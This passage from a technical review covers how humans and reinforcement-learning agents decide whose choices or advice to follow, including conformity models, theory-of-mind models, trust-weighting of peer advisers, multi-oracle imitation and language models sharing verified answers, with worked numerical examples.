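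Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity*, modelled how learners would evolve to use the majority's choices. When individual learning was hard, learners evolved to adjust how they used those choices to how similar they seemed to the others, as long as differences were common enough and the signs of similarity reliable enough. People did the same in an experiment, following the majority when they had a sign of similarity and the minority, about as strongly, when they had a sign of difference. In a second experiment, participants had no information about similarity, and most ignored what others had chosen even though they had nothing else to go on. That is reasonable for someone who thinks others are as likely as not to share their best option, because the majority's choice then has a 50% chance of being right for them.

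Following the minority worked only because there were two options. With ten paths, a learner that knows the crowd's favourite is wrong for it still has nine to choose from.

People can also learn from their own rewards whether a crowd is worth following. In the model that Schultner and colleagues propose, the value of an option is a weighted sum of its features, and the number of others choosing it is one of the features:

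$$Q(a) = s_{\text{own}}\,w_{\text{own}} + s_{\text{others}}\,w_{\text{others}}$$

Here $s_{\text{own}}$ is a feature of the option that the learner can see, such as the size of a rabbit it might hunt, and $s_{\text{others}}$ is the share of others who chose the option. Each reward or disappointment adjusts both weights. If others keep choosing options that give the learner poor rewards, $w_{\text{others}}$ becomes negative and the learner starts to avoid what others choose.

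In the first of six experiments, 285 people chose repeatedly between coloured squares while seeing what others had picked. The majority's choice paid best for one group, and the minority's paid best for the other. Everyone then chose between two new colours that paid equally well. On the first choice, 92% of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30% of the second. The same thing happened in another experiment that showed others' payoffs instead of their choices.

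This mechanism is fairly simple, and an artificial learner could use it unchanged. But it applies a single weight to the whole crowd. If half of the pickers want apples and half want mushrooms, the weight will tend towards zero, and the learner will ignore everyone, including the half that could have helped.

### Predicting what a route will reveal

To pick out the helpful half, the learner has to estimate *p* for each of them. In *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose a model of how people do this, called Rational Mentalizing. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others want and believe.

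The model is built around a game on a 12 by 11 grid. The player has to reach a particular treasure chest, and a coloured barrier may block the way. To pass it, the player needs an amulet of the same colour, which only one of several wizards has. The player loses 3 points for each move and 5 for each visit to a wizard, but can instead watch another agent take one step by giving up 1 point. The other agents want chests of their own, and the player doesn't know which. These agents know which wizard has the amulet, unless the player is told otherwise. No agent's actions affect what another can do.

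The model starts with a list of hypotheses about the other agent, each of which (θ) pairs a goal (which chest it wants) with a belief (which wizard it thinks has the amulet). For every hypothesis, a planning program computes $Q^{*}(s,a \mid \theta)$, the cost of reaching the goal after taking action *a* in state *s*. Like most inverse reinforcement learning, the model assumes that the agent is soft-optimal. Here the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(-\beta\, Q^{*}(s,a\mid\theta))$, where β sets how strongly the agent avoids costly actions. Ying and colleagues set it to 0.5. A step directly away from the target adds two moves to the route, one out and one back. At 3 points a move, that makes the step about 20 times less likely than a step towards the target. Bayes' rule then updates the probability of each hypothesis, so one or two steps can rule out a chest on the far side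 of the grid.

Next, the model plays each hypothesis forward. If hypothesis *i* is true, the other agent will follow a certain route, and after $T_i$ more steps that route will have shown the observer which wizard to visit. $C_i$ is what the observer would then still have to pay to carry out its own plan. The expected cost of watching agent *j* is

$$Q_{\text{obs}}^{\,j} = \sum_i p_i \left[\, c_{\text{obs}}\,T_i + C_i \,\right]$$

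where $p_i$ is the current probability of hypothesis *i* and $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the price of watching one step. The river example has two hypotheses. Both have a $T_i$ of 6, and $C_i$ is 2 if the picker crosses and 10 if it doesn't.

The observer compares this figure with $C_{\text{self}}$, the cost of acting now on what it already knows. If the figure is lower than $C_{\text{self}}$ for at least one agent, the observer watches the agent with the lowest figure for one step, updates its probabilities and compares again. Otherwise it acts alone.

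Two simplifications bias this comparison in opposite directions. The formula for $C_{\text{self}}$ adds up visits to every wizard that might have the amulet, although a real search would end when the player found it. With four equally likely wizards, that would take 2.5 visits on average instead of four, so the formula overestimates the cost of exploring alone. $Q_{\text{obs}}$ counts all $T_i$ steps and ignores the chance to stop early, even though the model reconsiders after each step. At the river with *p* at 0.5, the formula puts the cost of watching at 12, so the learner explores alone. Watching only the picker's first step would have lowered the expected cost to 9.5.

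### Four experiments with people

Ying and colleagues compared the model's choices with those of 298 people, each of whom played ten maps in one of four experiments. They fixed all the model's settings beforehand instead of fitting them to the data. They also tested three reduced models. The Rational Observer compares costs but doesn't reason about goals or beliefs. The Mentalizing Observer reasons about goals and beliefs but ignores costs, so it keeps watching as long as it might learn something. The Naive Observer does neither and watches until an expert reaches a wizard.

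The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and the number of steps people spent watching. Experiment 1 had one chest and the others had three.

| Experiment and agent watched | Full model | Rational Observer | Mentalizing Observer | Naive Observer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one expert | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 2: one expert | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| 3: first of two experts | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
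| 3: second of two experts | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 4: expert | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 4: novice | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.23 | −0.41 |

A model's predictions can correlate well with how much people watch others and still be twice as high. The researchers therefore also used a concordance coefficient, which reaches 1 only if the predicted numbers equal the observed ones. Across all four experiments, the coefficient was 0.89 for the full model and at most 0.21 for the others.

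On maps where players started close to the wizards, both the players and the full model hardly watched at all. The Mentalizing Observer kept watching because it could not compare the effort of watching with that of asking the wizards, which was lower on these maps.

The table is slightly weaker evidence for reasoning about goals than it appears. The Rational Observer decides once, at the start, and then watches for a fixed time, while the full model can stop after any step. Some of the gap between them may come from that freedom rather than from insight into what the other agent wants. A fairer test would let the Rational Observer reconsider as well.

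The fits also test how well the models describe people's behavior, rather than how well the method performs. All four models reproduced people's total costs well, so total cost is not a useful way to compare them. At 1 point a step, a few wasted glances barely change the score. A designer would want to know how many points the full model saves, particularly when watching carries a larger point penalty.

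People watched more than the full model predicted in all four experiments. The gap was largest where the model settled on one agent but people still occasionally glanced at the other. Ying and colleagues suggest that people were curious or doubted their own interpretation of the other agents. The model also gives no credit for stopping early, so it undervalues a quick look, which may explain part of the gap.

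### When a novice is the better one to watch

In the fourth experiment, one of the two other agents was a novice that didn't know which wizard had the amulet. If a barrier blocked its way, it went to the nearest wizard, then to the next, until it had the amulet, and then headed straight for its chest. The game no longer announced whether a wizard had handed anything over, so players had to infer this from where the agent went next.

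A novice's mistakes are informative too, and a rule such as "watch the expert" would ignore them. Suppose there are two wizards and the novice is standing next to one. After visiting that wizard, the novice either heads for the chest or turns towards the other wizard, and the player can work out from either move where the amulet is. With six wizards, the novice's first visit fails five times out of six, and a failure leaves five candidates. People mostly watched the novice on a map like the first and the expert on a map like the second, as the full model predicted.

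Before each map, players knew which agent was the expert and which was the novice. The model had the same information, as well as the novice's search routine. The experiment therefore did not test whether a learner could find out for itself who is skilled. The methods that estimate skill from behaviour could only partly fill this gap, because they assume that everyone shares a goal.

### Seeing where others stop

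A learner that can't see what others earn can sometimes infer it from how they move. In *Flexible social inference facilitates targeted social learning when rewards are not observable* (Hawkins, Berdahl and colleagues, 2022), people steered avatars around a screen in search of an invisible, slowly drifting spot that paid a bonus. The spot was the same for everyone, and its bonus never ran out. Players could see one another's movements but not one another's bonuses.

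People moved about half as fast when they were being paid, so a player whose avatar stopped had probably found the paying spot. A simulated learner that made this inference and moved towards stopped avatars did better in larger groups, with an average score above 0.2 in groups of three. Learners that copied someone at random, or drifted towards the middle of the group, stayed below 0.2 in groups of up to six. Among 682 human players, the average rose from 0.17 for people playing alone to 0.23 in groups of six, which was a larger rise than the two simpler rules could explain.

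A second experiment placed 28 people among computer-controlled avatars. The people moved toward avatars that had stopped, but only when they were earning no reward themselves. This fits the idea that learners watch others when the expected benefit outweighs what they give up to do so, because a player already in a rewarding spot has little to gain from anyone else.

In a third experiment, stopping was a less reliable sign of a good place because players settled for lower scores when rewards were noisier. Larger groups still did better, but their advantage seemed to shrink, a result that Hawkins and colleagues treat with caution.

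All of this depends on the shared goal. Without it, a stop shows only that the other agent has found something *it* likes.

### Learning from people with similar tastes

Goals can also be related but not identical. In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues (2024) studied this case by having groups of four collect salt from imaginary oceans. Each person had a grid of 121 tiles and 14 clicks. Neighbouring tiles yielded similar amounts, and rewards on the four grids had a correlation of about 0.6. A tile that yielded a lot of salt for one person was therefore likely to be in a good region for the others, though it usually wasn't their best tile. Everyone could see all the choices and rewards in the group without giving up clicks or salt, so they only had to decide how much weight to give this information.

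The researchers compared a solitary learner with three kinds of social learner. One tended to repeat others' choices. Another adjusted its estimate for exactly the tile it had seen someone try. The third, which they call Social Generalization, used others' results to estimate the surrounding tiles too, just as it did with its own results, but treated them as noisier:

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma^2_{\text{own}} + \delta\,\sigma^2_{\text{social}}$$

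Here δ is 1 for someone else's result and 0 for the learner's own. The larger the extra noise, the less a neighbour's result changes the learner's estimate.

Witt and colleagues let the four kinds compete in simulations over 500 generations. Whatever the starting mixture, Social Generalization took over completely. It also described human behaviour best in an experiment with 128 people. When someone found a rich tile, others became more likely to click next to it, and this effect was larger than the increase in copying the tile itself. People did not necessarily all use the same method, since Social Generalization was the best description of an estimated 57 of the 128.

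People also discounted others' results too heavily. In the simulations, the best value for the extra noise was about 3.2, while the human average was about 12.6. If these numbers are variances and the learner starts with a variance of 1, one result from someone else would move the learner's estimate for that tile about 24% of the way towards that result at the best value, but only about 7% at the human average. People who relied more on others earned more.

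In a follow-up, 156 people received the same instructions, but the correlation was only 0.1, and the solitary model described them best. In a further experiment, 132 people played both alone and in groups. In groups, they scored higher and made fewer clicks just to explore tiles they were uncertain about, so watching others had replaced some of their own exploration.

*Decision-Making in a Social Multi-Armed Bandit Task* (Adrian, Siddharth and colleagues, 2019) reports that people chose worse when playing with a partner whose odds differed from their own. Pairs of students took turns fishing at three ice holes. The chances of a catch were 30%, 60% and 90% for one player and the reverse for the other, so a player who pooled both players' catches would conclude that every hole was worth 60%. Many players seem to have done something like this. In the last 80 of 100 turns, players chose their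 best hole 56 times when alone and 30 times with a partner, and their total catch fell from 76 to 63. In a second experiment, the background colour showed whose turn it was, but half of the 32 players still found their best hole when alone and missed it with a partner.

The instructions may explain the difference. Witt and colleagues told participants that each person was collecting a different salt, and showed them example grids. Adrian and colleagues suspect that their players assumed they and their partners had the same odds. But neither of the team's experiments included a partner who did have the same odds, so merely having a partner may have distracted the players.

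Social Generalization applies the same extra noise to everyone. *Trust Issues*, by Lee, Chirkov and colleagues, aims to remove this limit with SCALE, a model that estimates a correlation ρ between the learner's rewards and those of each peer. If a peer's result at a tile is one standard deviation above average and ρ is 0.6, the learner should expect a reward 0.6 standard deviations above average there. If ρ is −0.6, it should expect 0.6 below, so a peer with opposite tastes is as useful as one with similar tastes. If ρ is 0, the learner should ignore the result.

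SCALE starts with every ρ at 0 and adjusts each one by comparing the learner's own estimates with the peer's results on the tiles the peer has tried. In simulations with one similar, one unrelated and one opposite peer, only a version given the true correlations from the start outperformed SCALE. Social Generalization did about as well as ignoring all the peers, even with its noise levels tuned to trust only the similar one. Lee and colleagues have not tested SCALE on people, and it works only if the learner can see what the peers earn, which many demonstrators keep private.

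### What an artificial learner would still need

People bring a lot of knowledge to these games that a program would have to be given or learn. To use the Rational Mentalizing model, a learner needs a planner that works out what the other agent would do next, given a goal and a belief. In the wizard game, the other agents move by the same rules as the player, so one planner works for all of them. A learner watching a picker with a ladder would need a planner that accounts for the ladder.

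It also needs a list of possible goals and beliefs. With three chests and five wizards there are only 15 combinations, and Ying and colleagues calculated the probabilities for every route in advance. A hundred possible goals and a thousand possible beliefs would give 100,000 combinations, each with its own planning problem. Inverse reinforcement learning could produce a shorter list from past behaviour if the learner has already watched enough agents.

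An incomplete list of possible goals is worse than a long one, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals listed. Suppose the list contains only apples and mushrooms, but the agent is gathering firewood. Its first three steps might have a probability of 0.02 if it wanted apples and 0.001 if it wanted mushrooms. Both explanations are poor, but if they started out equally likely, the learner becomes 95% sure that the agent wants apples. The learner can guard against this by adding a third, equally likely hypothesis that the agent moves at random. With four directions to choose from, a random agent would take those three steps with a probability of about 0.016, which lowers the probability of apples to 55%.

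The game is also easier than most shared environments because an agent moves only while the player is watching it, so the player misses nothing by looking away. On a road or in a forest, everyone moves at once, so a learner that watches one demonstrator misses what the others do and has to account for that when choosing whom to watch.

Finally, the model treats each map separately, so a learner that used it would never watch an agent on one map in order to understand it better on later ones. This can reduce the learner's rewards when the same agents are around for a long time. Lee and colleagues ran SCALE through five new environments in a row with the same three peers. Because SCALE kept its estimates of their preferences from one environment to the next, its rewards rose substantially over the rounds.

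## Weighing advice by the learner's own reward

With SCALE, the learner can infer how another agent's tastes relate to its own, but only if it sees that agent's rewards. When those rewards are private, the learner can try the other agent's choice and look at its own reward instead. Suppose it asks each picker at the fork which way to go, follows one of the answers and counts its apples. If the mushroom picker's answers keep leading to fewer apples, the learner can stop following them without learning that the picker wants mushrooms.

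An adviser is an agent that recommends an action to the learner. In most research on advice exchange, the adviser reports what it would do in the learner's place. This is more direct than watching another agent, because the advice concerns the learner's current state. But the advice is based on the adviser's own goal and abilities, so the learner still has to decide whether to follow it.

### How Peer Learning scores advice

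Derstroff, Cerrato and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Learning*, studied groups of agents that all start untrained. Each agent learns in its own copy of the same environment, with the same reward function. At every step it sends its state to its peers, and each peer replies with the action its current policy would choose. The agent then takes one of these actions or its own. After training, it must act alone.

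To choose, the agent gives each suggestion a weight. The simplest weight is the critic score, which is the agent's own action value for the suggested action:

$$v_j = Q_i(s,a_j)$$

Here *i* is the learner and *j* the adviser. This score depends only on the suggestion, so the agent keeps no record of who has given it good advice before.

A trust value provides that memory. After following adviser *j*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s′*, the agent updates its trust in *j*:

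$$v_j \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,v_j + \alpha\,\omega, \qquad \omega = r + \gamma\, Q_i(s',\pi_i(s'))$$

The outcome ω is the reward the agent just received plus the discounted value of then following its own policy $\pi_i$. The trust learning rate α sets how quickly new outcomes replace old ones.

Agents can also pool their outcomes in a shared leaderboard, which gives each adviser one weight for the whole group. This helps the group identify a poor adviser quickly but, like prestige cues, it relies on a shared goal. The critic score and the trust value use only the learner's own rewards and estimates, so in principle they would also work with advisers that have different goals. Derstroff and colleagues did not test this.

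Trust values have another weakness, which is that an adviser can earn trust just by being asked in a good place. In a grove where every path yields five apples, any suggestion looks excellent. The advantage correction removes this effect by subtracting what the agent expected from its own choice:

$$\omega = r + \gamma\, Q_i(s',\pi_i(s')) - Q_i(s,\pi_i(s))$$

Finally, the agent picks a suggestion at random, with higher probabilities for higher weights:

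$$P(j) = \frac{e^{v_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{v_k/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ controls how much the weights matter. It can fall during training, so that the agent samples widely at first and later sticks to the advisers with the highest weights.

### One update and one choice

Suppose the learner's trust in adviser A is 0.2. A suggests turning right, but the learner would have turned left, expecting a total reward of 1.0. The learner follows A, finds an apple worth 1 and arrives in a state it values at 0.5. With γ at 0.9, the corrected outcome is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.0 = 0.45. Derstroff and colleagues set α to 0.99, so the new trust value is 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.45, or about 0.45.

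At the next step, the learner chooses among its own suggestion (weight 0), adviser B's (weight −0.3), and adviser A's.

| Suggestion | Weight | Chosen at temperature 1 | Chosen at temperature 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's | 0.45 | 47% | 88% |
| The learner's own | 0 | 30% | 9% |
| B's | −0.3 | 22% | 2% |

The learner's earlier trust in A contributed only 0.002 to the new value. Recent outcomes should count for more when advisers are still learning, but with α at 0.99, the formula as written keeps almost nothing except the latest one. That would be a poor basis for a decision at the original fork, where it takes hundreds of trips to tell the two paths apart.

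### What trust added among honest peers

Derstroff and colleagues tested groups of four agents on simulated robots. They used an equal mixture of the critic score, trust value and leaderboard, with the advantage correction. They also ran a version in which the agent picked at random among the suggestions, and tested both versions in a grid room where the agent had to reach a goal at the edge. The table gives the average reward over all of training, which is higher when agents learn quickly as well as when their final policy is good.

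| Task | Solo learning | Random choice among suggestions | Peer Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,270 | 9,129 | 9,014 |
| Walker2d | 1,558 | 1,970 | 2,160 |
| Ant | 2,694 | 2,109 | 2,459 |
| Hopper | 2,059 | 2,483 | 2,123 |
| Room, 21 × 21 | 46 | 68 | 72 |
| Room, 27 × 27 | 32 | 69 | 58 |

Peer Learning beat both solo learning and random choice in only one of the four robot tasks, Walker2d. It also beat solo learning in Hopper, but by only 64 points, with standard deviations of 963 and 666. These numbers don't support the statement in the paper's text that Peer Learning gave stronger results than the baselines in three of the four tasks. The count would reach three if it included HalfCheetah, where Peer Learning came within 3% of the solo agent but did not beat it.

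The gains in the rooms were larger, but agents achieved most of them without using trust. In the bigger room, random choice did better than the full method. Peer Learning still easily beat two earlier approaches to advice. One allowed advice only early in training, until a fixed budget ran out, and did worse than solo learning in every task. The other, LeCTR, trains agents to decide when to advise, and scored 15 and 5 in the two rooms.

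A second comparison covers 13 combinations of the scoring rules, with scores from 0 to 100 averaged over the four robot tasks. Solo learning scored 59.7, random choice 65.0, the mixture used in the main experiments 67.1 and the best combination 68.2. Choosing at random accounts for 5.3 of the 8.5 points between solo learning and the best combination, or about 62%. The remaining 3.2 points may overstate the benefit of the best combination, because each combination had only five runs and the highest of 13 noisy averages tends to be partly luck.

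Four of the 13 combinations did worse than random choice. The trust value alone with the advantage correction scored lowest, at 62.6, compared with 66.4 without the correction. The correction lowered the score in four of the six combinations that the researchers tested with and without it. These results give little reason to prefer the correction, though the idea is sensible.

Random choice may help because four novices with different starting networks try different things, so each agent learns from a wider range of experience than it would produce alone. Honest peers at similar levels also give a trust rule few differences to detect. Trust rules are more useful when advisers differ in skill or honesty. In one test, two learners shared a group with a trained expert and a novice that never improved. They soon stopped following the novice, and they relied less on the expert once another learner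 had overtaken it. The rules also helped when one peer deliberately gave bad advice.

### One weight for an uneven adviser

A trust value or a leaderboard rank is a single number, so it hides partial expertise. Suppose an adviser advises well in the east wood and badly in the west, so that following it gains the learner 1 per step in the east and loses 1 per step in the west, compared with the learner's own choices. If the learner spends half its time in each wood, the adviser's average is zero, the same as that of an adviser whose suggestions make no difference. A learner that followed this adviser only in the east would gain an average of 0.5 per step.

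With α at 0.99, the trust value would jump between about 1 and −1 instead of settling at zero. The learner would trust the adviser most just after crossing from the east wood into the west, when it should stop doing so. One bad step there would lower its trust to about −0.98. At a temperature of 0.2, with only its own suggestion as an alternative, it would then follow the adviser about 0.7% of the time. It would probably still distrust the adviser when it got back to the east wood, because trust changes only when the learner follows the advice.

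Love, Ajoodha and Rosman, in *Should I Trust You?*, use a more careful record, but still keep one number per adviser. Their method, CLUE, is for contextual bandits, tasks in which the agent sees a state, chooses one action and receives a reward, and the next state doesn't depend on its choice. After each trial, advisers can tell the learner which action they consider best in that state. The learner compares this with its own action values and counts the advice as correct or incorrect. If it has judged *x* of an adviser's *n* recommendations correct, it estimates the adviser's reliability as

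$$\rho = \frac{x+1}{n+2}$$

An adviser with 8 correct recommendations out of 10 gets 0.75, and one with 5 out of 8 gets 0.6. The added constants keep the estimate near 0.5 until there is some evidence.

CLUE then combines the advice with Bayes' rule. If action *a* is the best one, an adviser recommends it with probability ρ and each of the other actions with probability (1 − ρ) / (|A| − 1), where |A| is the number of actions. (The paper's formula omits the division, which is inconsistent with its text.) Suppose there are eight actions and two advisers recommend different ones. The first adviser's choice has a 56% chance of being best, the second's has 28%, and the other six actions share the remaining 16%. If the advisers agree, their choice has a 97% chance of being best. The learner follows the recommendation most likely to be best with that same probability, and otherwise acts on its own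 estimates. If the probability is below a threshold, it ignores the advice.

Love and colleagues tested CLUE on 100 random problems, each with 1,024 states and eight actions. CLUE learned faster than a learner without advice when its adviser was always right, but more slowly than a learner that followed every recommendation. When the adviser was always wrong, the learner that followed every recommendation failed, while CLUE did about as well as the learner without advice. CLUE did better with seven advisers whose reliability ranged from 0 to 1 than with the single perfect adviser, because it could use their agreements and disagreements.

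Each of these advisers was equally reliable in every state, as CLUE assumes. Love and colleagues point out that nurses and orderlies advising a care robot would have different areas of expertise, but they do not address this problem. If an adviser were always right in half of the states and always wrong in the rest, CLUE would estimate its reliability at 0.5. If it were the only adviser, CLUE would follow its advice half the time in every state.

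### Judging advice with values that are still wrong

All these methods use the learner's own estimates to judge advice. This is circular, because the learner wants advice mainly when its estimates are poor, and it can't use poor estimates to tell good advice from bad. Derstroff and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could reject an expert's suggestion only because the agent's own action values are not yet accurate. The trust value has the same problem, since every outcome includes the learner's estimate of what comes next.

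Wrong estimates are worse than estimates of zero. A learner that values every action at zero gives all suggestions the same critic score and chooses among them at random, which worked fairly well in the robot tasks. But suppose the learner tries each path at the fork once and finds an apple only on the left, so it now values left at 1 and right at 0. This happens 20% of the time, even though right is better. If an expert apple picker then recommends right, and the learner chooses by critic score at a temperature of 0.2, it will follow the expert only 0.7% of the time. More trips to the left will bring the estimate for left down towards its true value of 0.5, but even then the learner will take the advice only about once in 13 trips, and until it does, it gets no new evidence that the advice was good.

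Early mistakes may have a lasting effect on CLUE's estimates of its advisers. In the test with seven advisers, CLUE ranked all seven correctly, but after 80,000 trials its estimate was still only 0.82 for the perfect adviser and 0.11 for the one that was always wrong. Love and colleagues warn that the learner evaluates advice poorly early in training, and CLUE never removes those early evaluations from its counts.

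The problem is worse for longer plans, such as fetching the ladder from the shed. A learner that can't yet use the ladder sees no value in walking to the shed, so it rejects the advice. It can only discover the plan's value by following the adviser for longer.

### Letting the adviser finish

Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, avoid this by measuring what happens when the adviser takes over. Their algorithm, MAMBA, starts with several existing policies, called oracles, as advisers. In some training episodes, the learner acts for a randomly chosen length of time, then hands control to a randomly chosen adviser, which finishes the episode. The learner adds up the rewards from that point on and uses these totals to train a separate network for each adviser *k*. Each network estimates $V^k(s)$, the reward the learner would collect if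 adviser *k* took over in state *s*.

The totals use the learner's reward function, so the advisers' goals don't enter the calculation. The evaluation also doesn't depend on how good the learner's own policy is. If the adviser walks to the shed, fetches the ladder and picks the fruit, the fruit counts towards the value of handing over control at the start.

MAMBA's benchmark is the value of the best adviser in each state:

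$$f^{\max}(s) = \max_k V^k(s)$$

A learner could follow whichever adviser has the highest value in its current state. Cheng and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this policy is at least as good as every adviser in every state. In their example, one adviser always goes left, the other always goes right, and each earns 1/2, so an overall score would rank them equally. Switching from one to the other once earns 3/4, and switching twice earns the maximum of 1.

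Following the best adviser adds nothing if one adviser is best everywhere, because the learner then just copies it. MAMBA therefore looks one step ahead and aims for the action that maximises

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[f^{\max}(s')\right]$$

This resembles generalised policy improvement, the rule that PsiPhi-learning uses, but it takes the maximum over advisers after the next state is known. Suppose a ferry lands in the east or west wood with equal probability. Adviser A would earn 1 in the east and nothing in the west, and adviser B the reverse. Generalised policy improvement values the ferry at 0.5, because it assumes the learner will stick with one adviser after boarding. MAMBA values it at 1, because the learner can pick the right adviser on landing. If a footpath offered a guaranteed 0.7, only a learner using MAMBA would take the ferry. But Cheng and colleagues also construct a case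 in which looking ahead earns only 3/4, while following the currently best adviser earns the maximum.

In practice, the learner has only estimates of the advisers' values. MAMBA controls how much it relies on them with a parameter λ between 0 and 1. It scores an action by

$$\hat{A}_\lambda(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\tau \ge t} \lambda^{\tau-t}\left(r_\tau + \hat{f}(s_{\tau+1}) - \hat{f}(s_\tau)\right)\right]$$

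where $\hat f$ is the estimate of $f^{\max}$. With λ at 0, only the first term remains, and the learner relies entirely on the advisers' values one step ahead. With λ at 1, the intermediate values of $\hat f$ cancel, which leaves the learner's own total reward minus a baseline that doesn't depend on the action. This is ordinary reinforcement learning. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, a learner with λ at 0 overtook its adviser but stopped short of the best possible score. A λ of 0.9 worked best, and 0.5 was worse than either.

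In four simulated control tasks, MAMBA with λ at 0.9 outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning and AggreVaTeD, which learns from a single adviser. The advisers were partly trained networks, and some were very weak; in CartPole, the best scored 87 and the worst 9. Adding weaker advisers to the best one still helped, presumably because some were better in particular states. The benefit shrank in tasks with more complex robots. With more advisers, each got fewer test runs, so the value estimates were less accurate.

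*Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) criticises MAMBA for picking at random which adviser to test, because it then needs many episodes to find the best one for a given state. A successor, MAPS, chooses more selectively. The paper adds another method, RPI, which extends the set of advisers so that the learner can keep improving even if all the original ones are poor. MAMBA has difficulty in that case, and Cheng and colleagues state that MAMBA's advisers cannot be completely random.

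A designer must also be able to hand control to an adviser. A picker that only answers questions can't finish the learner's trip, but a handover is easy if the advisers are programs that can run on the learner's robot. Even then, the learner has to accept whatever the adviser does, which could reduce the learner's reward if a mushroom picker finishes the day. Cheng and colleagues tested only advisers trained for the learner's own task.

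### A value for each adviser in each state

Multi-adviser Q-learning gets a similar estimate from advisers that only recommend actions. It builds on Li and colleagues' two-level Q-learning, in which the learner keeps one table of values for each action in each state and another for each adviser in each state. Two-level Q-learning copies an adviser's value from the value of the action it recommends, $Q(s,a_k)$. Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that this makes advisers' values depend on the learner's own policy, which is poor early in training. The learner may therefore no longer need an adviser by the time its policy is good enough to identify the best one.

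They replace the copied value with one that the learner updates separately:

$$H(s,k) \leftarrow H(s,k) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma\, H(s',k) - H(s,k)\,\right]$$

Here $H(s,k)$ is the value of following adviser *k* from state *s* onwards. The full version also has separate entries for what the other agents are doing. In the ladder example, suppose the walk to the shed and the trip to the tree earn nothing and the third step earns 1. With γ at 0.9, the adviser's value at the start is 0.81, even if the learner doesn't know how to use a ladder. The learner still has to follow the adviser often enough for updates to carry that reward back to the earlier states in the table, so the new values aren't reliable at first either.

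To get through this early period, the learner lets the advisers vote. An action's score is the highest value among the advisers that recommend it, plus the sum of the other recommending advisers' values divided by the number of times the learner has visited the state. Suppose two advisers with values of 0.4 and 0.3 recommend left, and one with a value of 0.6 recommends right. On the first visit, left wins by 0.7 to 0.6. On the tenth visit, left scores 0.43, so right wins.

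The vote has two weaknesses. If most advisers are mushroom pickers, they would win the early votes, just as they would mislead a learner that copied the crowd. Support can also lower an action's score when values are negative. If two advisers with values of −0.3 and −0.4 favour left, left scores −0.7 on the first visit. It then loses to an action whose only supporter has a value of −0.6, although both advisers for left have higher values than that supporter.

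Subramanian and colleagues ran most of their tests in Pommerman, a game in which players try to blow each other up with bombs and receive a reward only at the end. In one test, each of four advisers knew a single skill, such as escaping from an opponent or collecting useful items, and gave nearly random advice the rest of the time. Their method did better than five other algorithms, including the original two-level method, and better than the average adviser. This is direct evidence that a learner can use state-by-state values to combine partial experts. The average adviser is easy to beat, however, because each one gives nearly random advice outside its own skill.

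The researchers also added their method's components to the original method one at a time. With the four specialists, voting helped only slightly because they seldom agreed. Evaluating advisers separately from the learner's policy and tracking the other player's actions each helped more. In another test, where the advisers ranged from good to random, separate evaluation helped most. The complete method also appeared to beat the best adviser in that test, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a harder version with two teams of two, it beat the other algorithms but not the best adviser.

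The method also protects the learner by gradually reducing how often it consults advisers, until it acts entirely on its own action values. The schedule is fixed in advance, regardless of whether the advice is good. ADMIRAL-DM, the algorithm in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning* (2021), also relies less on its single adviser over time. When it relied heavily on a very poor adviser early on, it began to recover, but after 300,000 episodes its total reward was still lower than that of a learner without advice.

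### Language models that share answers

The circularity disappears if something other than the learner can check the results. For example, developers often train language models on mathematics problems using a program that marks each final answer right or wrong. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm, HACPO, in which different models each write several answers to the same problem. The program marks them all, and every model trains on all the answers, including the other models'. After training, each model works alone.

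Sharing answers can harm models even when the answers are marked correctly. When the researchers had models share answers without adjusting for differences between them, all six models in the main comparison ended up worse than after solo training. Two scored lower than before training. One of these, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, dropped from 78.9% to 69.1% on average across seven mathematics tests. In Peer Learning, by contrast, even choosing randomly among suggestions helped. One difference is that a peer learner tries each suggestion itself and sees what happens next, while these models adjust their own writing to match text that they might never have produced.

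HACPO first adjusts for ability. It measures each model's average score on the current batch of problems, $P_k$, and uses the ratios between these averages to set a fair standard for each model. Suppose model A gets 60% of the batch right and model B gets 30%. On one problem, 75% of A's answers and 25% of B's are correct. Each model's standard is the average of its own score on that problem and the other's adjusted score, with B's score doubled for A and A's halved for B. A's standard is therefore (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625, and B's is (0.25 + 0.375) / 2 ≈ 0.31. A correct answer scores 1, so it exceeds the standard by 0.375 for A and by 0.69 for B.

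The same ratio determines how strongly the models learn from each other. HACPO doubles the 0.69 to about 1.38 when B trains on A's correct answer, and halves the 0.375 to about 0.19 when A trains on B's. It then divides both figures by the spread of the marks. HACPO also gives less weight to another model's answer if the learner would have been unlikely to write it, and limits how far such answers can change the learner. Training became unstable without these limits.

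With the adjustments, all six models improved more than they did through solo training. Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 3.6 percentage points over GSPO, a solo method, even though they gave GSPO twice as many answers per model. The average gain is about 2.7 points over each model's best solo result, which sometimes came from a different method or from GSPO with fewer answers. In another test, three small models from different families each gained 1.6 to 1.9 points over GSPO with three times as many answers.

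This setting is much easier than the wood because all the models have the same goal and the program marks every model's answers by the same standard. A model with a different goal could in principle re-mark the shared answers by its own standard, but Zhang and colleagues did not try this, and for many goals no program can check the answers.

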